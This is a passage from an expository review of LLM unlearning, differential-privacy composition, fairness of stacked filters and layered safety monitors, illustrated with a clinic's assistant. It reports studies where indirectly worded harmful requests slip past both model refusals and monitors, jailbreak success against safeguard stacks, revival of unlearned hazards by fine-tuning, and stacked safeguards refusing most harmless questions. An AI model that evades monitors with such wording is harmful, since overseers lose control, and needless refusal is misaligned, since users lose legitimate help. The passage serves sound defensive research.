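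A later deletion can also bring back what an earlier one removed. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (Belieni, Erthal and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by restricting each update ΔW so that ΔW · x = 0 for every layer input x produced by the deleted examples. The first layer then gives the same outputs for those examples as before, so the next layer receives the same inputs, and so on up to the model's output. Unlike the gradient projections described earlier, this guarantee holds for steps of any size. It covers only the stored examples, so the model's response to a paraphrase of the deleted text may still change. Future deletions also can't change how a layer acts on the protected input directions, which limits the updates available to them.

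A method that protects general knowledge sometimes just forgets less of the text it was meant to delete. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), four requests to delete news text reduced retained knowledge by 37% with a standard method. Adding a term that separates deleted from kept text in the model's activations limited this reduction to 3%. But with the added term, the forgetting score fell from 0.84 to 0.60 over the four requests, while the standard method's score rose from 0.56 to 1.00.

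These comparisons vary the number of requests but not their order. *ICCU* (2026) argues that the final model should behave the same whatever order the requests arrive in. That seems reasonable for patients to expect, since none of them chose the order.

### What else goes missing

Unlearning can damage validity on topics close to the deleted ones. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) took keywords from hazardous text and wrote harmless questions about them. An automated judge scored the original models' answers above 7 out of 10 on average and gave none the lowest score. After unlearning with four methods, 32% to 75% of the answers got the lowest score, usually because they were incomplete or gibberish. One model that had unlearned biological hazards with RMU couldn't coherently explain how virology relates to medicine.

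They also trained another model to find questions that broke each unlearned model, and up to 98.7% of those questions got the lowest score. This shows that failures are easy to find, but it gives little indication of how often ordinary users would encounter them.

In this experiment, neither attempt to restore the answers lost through unlearning reliably achieved both validity and harmlessness. Fine-tuning an unlearned model on the failed questions restored its answers to the related ones, but the share of harmful responses on the deleted topics rose from zero to 10% with one training method and 90% with another. The researchers then repeated the unlearning with the failed questions added to the material to keep. Harmful responses stayed at zero, but the share of related questions with the lowest score went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then 65.2%, then 27.6% over three rounds.

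Unlearning can make a model refuse more often or less often. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) counts it as a hole when a model that reads images starts refusing harmless questions it used to answer. Unlearning aimed at refusals makes a model refuse less, including on other topics, as in the earlier results from *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*.

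Deletion can also affect fairness, especially if one group makes most of the requests. *Unlearning Under Imbalance* (2026) tested this with invented people and a model that reads images. When the model had to forget half of the right-wing men, steering its activations left it answering 31.4% of questions about those men correctly, with a disparity of 23.3 between groups. A method that also removed group information improved fairness, cutting the disparity to 0.2, but made forgetting slightly worse, with 34.8% of questions answered correctly.

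In a cruder form of forgetting, *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (2026) made CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, stop recognising a whole group, young women. Its accuracy on older women then rose by 60 to 71 points, probably because it now labelled nearly all women as old. This shows that probability removed from one answer has to go to another, although forgetting a whole group doesn't resemble a request from an individual patient.

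Unlearning can also be used directly for fairness. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) uses it to weaken stereotypes while training the model to retain statements that contradict them, and adds safeguards against reversing the bias.

### Erased or only hidden?

The LoRA edits that revived hazardous knowledge were about unrelated facts, so they can't have taught it. Gradient difference must have suppressed much of the knowledge without removing it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, attribute such reversals to weights that played no part in the harmful answer until unlearning made them suppress it. Later training easily disturbs these weights, which brings the answer back.

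Their method, FDCU, puts erasure, durable safety and general ability into one constrained objective. It maximises forgetting while limiting changes to two kinds of weight: those that matter for general knowledge and those that didn't originally promote the harmful answer. In practice, it multiplies the update to each weight by

1/(1 + αf) · 1/(1 + βh),

where f is the weight's importance for general knowledge, and h is 1 if the weight did not promote the harmful answer and 0 if it did. The constants α and β set how strict the limits are. With β = 9, for example, a potential suppressor moves at most a tenth as far as it otherwise would.

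Retraining Qwen2.5 3B on a fifth of the deleted material then raised its accuracy on the biological questions from 36.7% to 42.3% after gradient ascent, but only from 30.9% to 31.5% after FDCU. With CIR, an earlier method whose forgetting loss FDCU borrows for this test, accuracy rose from 31.4% to 32.3%, so the new constraint seems to add little here. Resistance to harmful requests was tested in a separate experiment with a different loss, so the results don't show one model that has both lost the hazardous knowledge and learned to respond safely.

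### Deleting a patient is not like deleting a poison

When a patient withdraws her notes, the ideal result is the model that training without them would have produced. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) define unlearning in general this way in *SoK*, a survey of the field. That ideal suits privacy, but it may not make a model safe when the knowledge to be removed is hazardous. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a model can rebuild a dangerous capability from harmless facts. For example, a medical assistant retrained without one article on poisons may still work out a lethal dose from the ordinary pharmacology its doctors need it to know.

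Unlearning that makes a model safe doesn't necessarily make it private. The model may score no better than chance on hazardous questions while its weights still hold the information. That may be good enough if the aim is to stop harmful answers and only the clinic can access the weights, but Ren and colleagues note that data protection law may require the information to be actually removed.

Forgetting too much can also be a privacy failure. Suppose a model that never saw a patient's notes would guess her diagnosis correctly 20% of the time. If the unlearned model never gets it right, that suggests someone deleted something. This model would get the best mark on a safety test, but its score in *FIT to Forget* would be 0. That score would be 1 at 20% accuracy and 0.5 at either 10% or 30%.

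Barez and colleagues consider privacy the more promising use of unlearning, because it targets a specific set of records rather than a capability spread across the model. Even for privacy, the methods tested here only approximate retraining and provide no differential privacy guarantee.

### Why a general exam misses the damage

MMLU covers 57 subjects, so if unlearning reduced a model from 60% accuracy to guessing in one of them, an equally weighted average would fall by only 0.6 points. In the knowledge-hole experiments, RMU lowered the MMLU score from 58.5% to 57.4%, while the answers to 46% of the harmless related questions got the lowest mark. Fifty edited facts are also far too few to show up in such an average. Swapping the order of MEMIT and Wanda changed edit success by 24 points and MMLU by less than one point.

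Multiple-choice tests also hide damage because they only measure which of a few options the model assigns the highest probability, so a model can pass without being able to write a sentence. After gradient ascent, Llama still scored 50% on MMLU, down from 62%, but its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 5.5 to infinity.

A test can even overlap with the examples used to preserve the model's knowledge during unlearning. In three of the four knowledge-hole experiments, TruthfulQA scores rose after unlearning, probably because TruthfulQA was among those examples. A clinic would learn more by retesting the model on the doses it corrected, the patients whose records it deleted and some harmless questions close to what it removed.

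## Which guarantees survive when filters and other safeguards are stacked?

A clinic can also add safeguards around its assistant without changing the model's weights, such as a screen on incoming questions, a scorer that picks the best of several drafts, or a filter on finished answers. These can't damage what the model has learned. But developers usually test each safeguard by itself, and a property that holds for every part may not hold for the whole system.

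### A filter that reads the patient files

A later filter preserves differential privacy if it doesn't consult the patient files, but a blocklist of patients' names can break the guarantee because it depends on those files. Suppose the clinic blocks every answer that contains a patient's name, and somebody asks the assistant for a short story about a woman called Maria Okafor. The story appears only if she isn't a patient. Adding her record therefore changes the probability of the story from nearly 1 to 0, which no finite ε allows, even if the model never learned her name.

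*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about filters that stop a model from repeating its training data word for word. Such a filter blocks a passage exactly when it matches some training example, so any passage that gets through can't have been in the data. Training the model privately doesn't help, because the leak comes from the filter. The clinic could instead block every surname on a public list, which would reveal nothing about its patients but would also block answers about Parkinson's disease.

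Filters applied before training can leak information too. Models memorise repeated text, so removing near-duplicate records should help privacy, but it also makes whether one record is kept depend on the others. Debenedetti and colleagues planted 256 images that each resembled one target picture but not one another. They then removed near-duplicates and trained an image classifier with differential privacy. Adding or removing the target changed the filtered training set by 256 images. Training runs with a nominal ε of 1, 1.5 and 3 had a true ε of at least 7.5, 17 and 22, respectively. The planted images make this close to a worst case, but differential privacy is supposed to cover worst cases. A clinic whose guarantee covers whole patients could avoid the problem by removing near-duplicates only within each patient's own notes.

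A safeguard built from private data can keep that data private if it adds its own noise. Suppose a clinic trains a scorer on doctors' confidential comparisons of pairs of answers. The clinic's assistant writes several drafts and returns the highest-scoring one, so each returned answer leaks a little about the doctors' judgements. Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, add random noise to the scores before picking a draft. If one person's data can change a score by at most Δ, noise of scale 2Δ/ε makes each choice ε-differentially private.

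This noise may have no extra cost. A scorer makes mistakes, and always taking the top score favours answers that it overrates, so some noise improves the choice anyway. In Jain and colleagues' analysis, privacy requires no more noise than quality does whenever

ε ≥ 2Δ√C / s,

where s is the typical size of the scorer's errors and C measures how far the ideal answers are from those the model usually writes. With Δ = 0.1, s = 0.35 and C = 2, the threshold is about 0.8. Above it, the same noise meets both requirements, so their interaction is negative. In practice nobody knows C, so a developer can't verify that the threshold has been reached. The guarantee also covers only one answer at a time.

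### Adding up the privacy budget

*Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer that pays for health insurance and can see how many employees are having cancer treatment. A single count doesn't identify anyone, but if the count rises on the day a new employee starts, the employer can guess that the new employee is having treatment. Adding noise to each count hides the change, but every further count gives the employer another chance to detect it.

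Basic composition limits the total privacy loss across releases. When each release uses fresh noise, the probability of a series of results is the product of the separate probabilities. Changing one record can multiply each probability by at most e^ε, so it can multiply the product of k of them by at most e^(kε). Ten releases at ε = 0.1 therefore have a total ε of at most 1, so changing one record can multiply the probability of the series by at most e, or about 2.72.

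For pure privacy, Steinke shows that this sum can't be improved in general. The full cost arises when one record raises all ten counts and the noise happens to be positive in all ten, which happens only once in 1,024 times. Advanced composition takes advantage of that rarity by allowing a small slack, δ. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, quote the standard formula:

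total ε = kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k · ln(1/δ)).

The table uses ε = 0.1 per release and a slack of one in 100,000.

| Releases | Total ε, basic | Total ε, advanced |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.62 |
| 30 | 3.0 | 2.94 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.85 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 25.7 |

Both bounds are valid, so the clinic can use whichever is smaller. The advanced bound becomes smaller at 29 releases. Kairouz and colleagues also derived the exact limit, under which reducing the total for ten releases to 0.8 requires a slack of about 0.0003, roughly 30 times the slack in the table. So simple addition is about right for a handful of safeguards.

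The private scorer's privacy loss adds up with each answer. At ε = 0.8 per answer, ten answers can bring the total to 8, which allows one record to change the probability of a given set of answers by a factor of about 3,000. A privately trained model incurs privacy loss only during training, because all its later answers are post-processing.

Otherwise unrelated safeguards must also share the privacy budget. Suppose ten safeguards each need a count from the patients' notes, and the total must stay at ε = 1. Under basic composition, an equal split gives each count ε = 0.1, which requires ten times as much noise as using the whole budget would. The privacy losses only add, but the harm filter and the fairness correction both become less accurate. The clinic can limit this by building as many safeguards as possible from public data.

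### Harmlessness after blocking and after rewriting

If every answer is harmless, a later filter that only blocks answers leaves a set of harmless answers. (This assumes that saying nothing is harmless, which in medicine it often isn't.)

A low rate of harm is less robust than a guarantee. Suppose one answer in 100 is harmful, and a filter for writing style blocks 50 of the harmless ones. The filter adds no harmful answers, but it raises their share from 1% to 2%. If the clinic generates new answers until one passes, its doctors will see harmful answers twice as often as before.

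Rewriting answers after they pass a harm filter can break even a perfect guarantee that they are harmless. For example, a tool that shortens text might turn "one tablet a day, but none during pregnancy" into "one tablet a day". The harm filter should therefore come after any rewriting but before any rebalancing between groups.

Changing the request can also backfire. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a safeguard that sends the model several slightly garbled copies of a request, then returns a refusal if most of the replies are refusals and one of the other replies if not. With Vicuna 7B, a model from 2023, the safeguard cut the success rate of harmful requests from 76% to 54%. With Llama 2 7B, on a different set of requests, the rate rose from 42% to 53%. The increase could be chance, but a real effect is plausible because garbling a request can also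 disrupt the model's tendency to refuse.

### Two fair filters can make an unfair pair

An example adapted from Dwork and Ilvento shows that stacking two fair filters can produce an unfair result. Each filter passes 75% of acceptable texts about group 1 and 75% of those about group 2, so each is fair by that measure. Every acceptable text about group 1 has a 75% chance of passing each filter. For group 2, half of the acceptable texts always pass, and the other half have a 50% chance of passing each filter. If the filters decide independently on each text, 56.25% of acceptable texts about group 1 pass both (0.75²), compared with 62.5% of those about group 2 (the average of 1 and 0.25).

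Dwork and Ilvento's version requires only one positive decision out of two, as when a student needs a place at just one college. This reverses the disadvantage, with 93.75% of group 1 and 87.5% of group 2 succeeding. An auditor who knew only the filters' average pass rates couldn't tell which group would do worse, or by how much. The gap can be much larger. Suppose texts must pass both filters, and the filters block the same quarter of the texts about group 1 but non-overlapping quarters of those about group 2. Then 75% of the texts about group 1 survive, but only 50% of those about group 2.

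Components with different purposes can also interfere when they compete for the same space. Dwork and Ilvento's example is a web page with room for one advertisement. Suppose a job advertiser bids for 50% of qualified people, whether or not they have a new baby. A shop selling household goods bids for 80% of new parents and 20% of everyone else, and it wins whenever both bid. The job advertisement then reaches 10% of the qualified new parents and 40% of the others, although the job advertiser treated both groups alike. One remedy is to choose an advertiser at random before anyone bids. With equal odds, the job advertisement reaches 25% of both groups, but the page sometimes stays empty.

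Correcting the result for one group may leave a smaller group worse off. If the job advertiser is reaching too few women and bids more for women in general, it may equalize the totals for men and women by reaching more women without children, but still lose every new mother to the shop.

In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) apply this to systems in which one model's output is another's input, such as a chatbot that writes prompts for an image generator. They point out that the Gemini controversy was harder to understand because outsiders couldn't see how the text related to the images. They think one model might eventually help enforce fairness in another, but it could also reinforce its own blind spots. Their argument is conceptual, and they acknowledge that they didn't develop it mathematically.

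Many filters are unfair on their own, and stacking them can compound the unfairness. The image-prompt filter described earlier would turn an even mix of benign prompts in Standard American English and Chicano English into 60/40. Two such filters with independent errors would make it 69/31, and three would make it 77/23. The model's training data may already be skewed. Anthis and colleagues cite work by Lucy and colleagues on "quality" filters for training text, which may exclude some people's writing more than others'.

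### How much protection does another filter add?

Suppose three filters each block 2% of good answers, and any one of them can block an answer. Together they block between 2% of good answers, if they all block the same ones, and 6%, if no two filters block the same one. If their errors are independent, they block 5.9%.

Overlapping errors therefore reduce the number of good answers lost, but they also reduce protection. If two filters miss shares p₁ and p₂ of harmful answers and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss

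p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)].

The same formula gives the share of good answers that both filters wrongly block. The table shows two filters that each miss 10% of harmful answers and wrongly block 2% of good ones.

| Correlation of errors | Harmful answers that both miss | Good answers that either blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4.0% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 2% |

Most clinics are better off when their filters' errors are independent, but filters trained for the same purpose rarely make independent errors. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, rewrote 647 harmful requests in blunt, direct and indirect wording without changing their aim. Gemma 4 31B, a recent open model, answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. Seven monitors, four that read text and three that read the model's activations, also flagged far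 fewer of the indirect versions.

The model's own refusals and the monitor therefore tend to fail on the same requests. With indirect wording, the model answered 53% of the requests and the Qwen3Guard monitor missed 60%. If these failures were independent, 32% of the requests would have got past both, but about 39% did.

Of the 21 possible pairs of monitors, 15 also missed the same requests more often than they would have if their misses were independent. The table covers the 344 requests that the model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. A false alarm is a flag on an ordinary chat message.

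| Set-up | False alarms | Requests missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single monitor | 1% | 153 |
| The same monitor, more sensitive | 1.8% | 116 |
| Best pair, either can flag | 1.8% | 108 |
| Best pair, average of their scores | 1% | 133 |
| All seven | 1% | 184 |

Adding a second monitor helped little more than making the first one more sensitive did. Using all seven monitors was worse than using the best one alone, because all seven had to share a single limit on false alarms. If their false alarms never coincided, each could flag only about 0.14% of ordinary messages.

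Karne attributes the shared misses to the monitors' use of explicit wording as a sign of harm. Shifting Qwen3Guard's activations toward bluntness, without changing the text, raised the share of answered requests that it flagged from 26% to 100%. Training it on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings raised the share it caught from 24% to 89%. Training one monitor this way helped far more than adding others that missed the same requests.

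### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured the drawbacks of a whole stack of safeguards. They added seven to Vicuna 7B, including a guard model that checks requests and answers, a cautionary instruction, and the safeguard that garbles requests. They sent it harmful requests adapted to each set-up and 100 harmless questions on similar topics.

| Set-up | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless questions refused |
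|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% |
| The other six | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |

Adding the six other safeguards to the guard model gave almost no extra protection and more than tripled refusals of harmless questions. This doesn't show that a clinic could safely rely on the guard model alone, because 19% of requests rewritten by another method still succeeded against it.

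If the safeguards only blocked, the full stack would have refused the 60% of questions that at least one safeguard refused alone. It refused 83%, including 23 questions that no safeguard had refused alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to the two safeguards that change what the model reads, the cautionary instruction and the garbled copies. Together these caused refusals that neither caused alone, and other safeguards were then applied to a model whose behaviour had already changed.

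The refusals compound considerably, since the 83% refusal rate is well above the roughly 68% expected if refusals were independent. The paper calculates an independent rate of 81%, which makes the interaction look small, but it counts the unprotected model's own 8% of refusals seven times instead of once.

Adding up the results of separate tests also overstated the protection. For the six safeguards without the guard model, those results suggested that 47% of harmful requests would succeed, but 57% did.

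The refusal rates would be lower for ordinary questions, because the researchers chose harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. The full stack refused all but two of another set of 400 harmless questions, which came from a benchmark for excessive refusal. With Llama 2, it refused every question in both sets, though that model refused half of one set and 88% of the other without any safeguards.

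A filter's error rate also depends on the kind of input. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one of their filters to block 1% of general instructions, but it blocked 26% of the harmless questions in the main test. *TRACE* found large differences among 18 guard models. The ShieldGemma series and Llama Guard 2 wrongly blocked safe content far more often than they missed unsafe content, while Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard did the opposite. When any filter can block an answer, the whole stack wrongly blocks at least as much safe content as its most overcautious filter.

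### Teaching a rule, rewarding it or forcing it

A filter can only choose among the answers a model writes, so it doesn't help if none of them meets every constraint. *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (Mahesh, 2025) compared ways to make a model meet two constraints at once. Each sentence had to describe a worker in one of 20 occupations using at least one of ten words about assertiveness, such as "confident", and at least one of ten about warmth, such as "caring". This was meant to avoid stereotypes such as the caring nurse and the confident engineer. Three ordinary chat models that hadn't been told the rule never used both kinds of word in one sentence, so a filter would have rejected every sentence they wrote.

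The main comparison was between fine-tuning on 750 good examples, preference training (DPO) on 750 pairs of better and worse sentences, and hard decoding, which lets the model write only sentences that satisfy the rule.

| Method | Sentences that met both constraints | Different word pairs, of 100 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 99.9% | 100 | 67.8 |
| Preference training | 4.5% | 24 | 76.8 |
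| Hard decoding | 100% | 13 | 29.5 |

Hard decoding was the most fluent of the three methods by Mahesh's measure, GPT-2 perplexity, which takes lower values to mean more fluent text, although Mahesh says it severely reduced fluency. The measure favors hard decoding, which used a version of GPT-2 to write the sentences and picked the most predictable ones, while the other two methods used Llama 3.1 8B. Hard decoding more clearly reduced variety. The model kept repeating phrases like "confident and caring", so every sentence met the rule but the collection was monotonous.

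In Mahesh's experiment, preference training did reward meeting both constraints together, because the better sentence in each pair had both kinds of word and the worse one didn't. In theory, a strong enough reward of this kind can make nearly every sentence comply, as long as the original model has some chance of writing one that does. Mahesh therefore goes too far in concluding that preference training can't teach a model to meet two constraints together, on the grounds that it only ranks one answer above another. The poor result may have more to do with the set-up, since preference training used a quarter of the learning rate of fine-tuning and skipped the usual first stage of imitating good examples.

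Fine-tuning also had an easier task than its score suggests, because its examples came from 18 sentence templates filled with the same 20 words that the test looked for. The model could do well by learning to fill in the templates. It is less clear that fine-tuning would teach it a constraint such as "accurate and harmless", which no list of words can define.

Hard decoding enforces exactly the rule it is given. When Mahesh required either kind of word instead of both, 72% of the sentences had only words about assertiveness, 28% had only words about warmth, and none had both.
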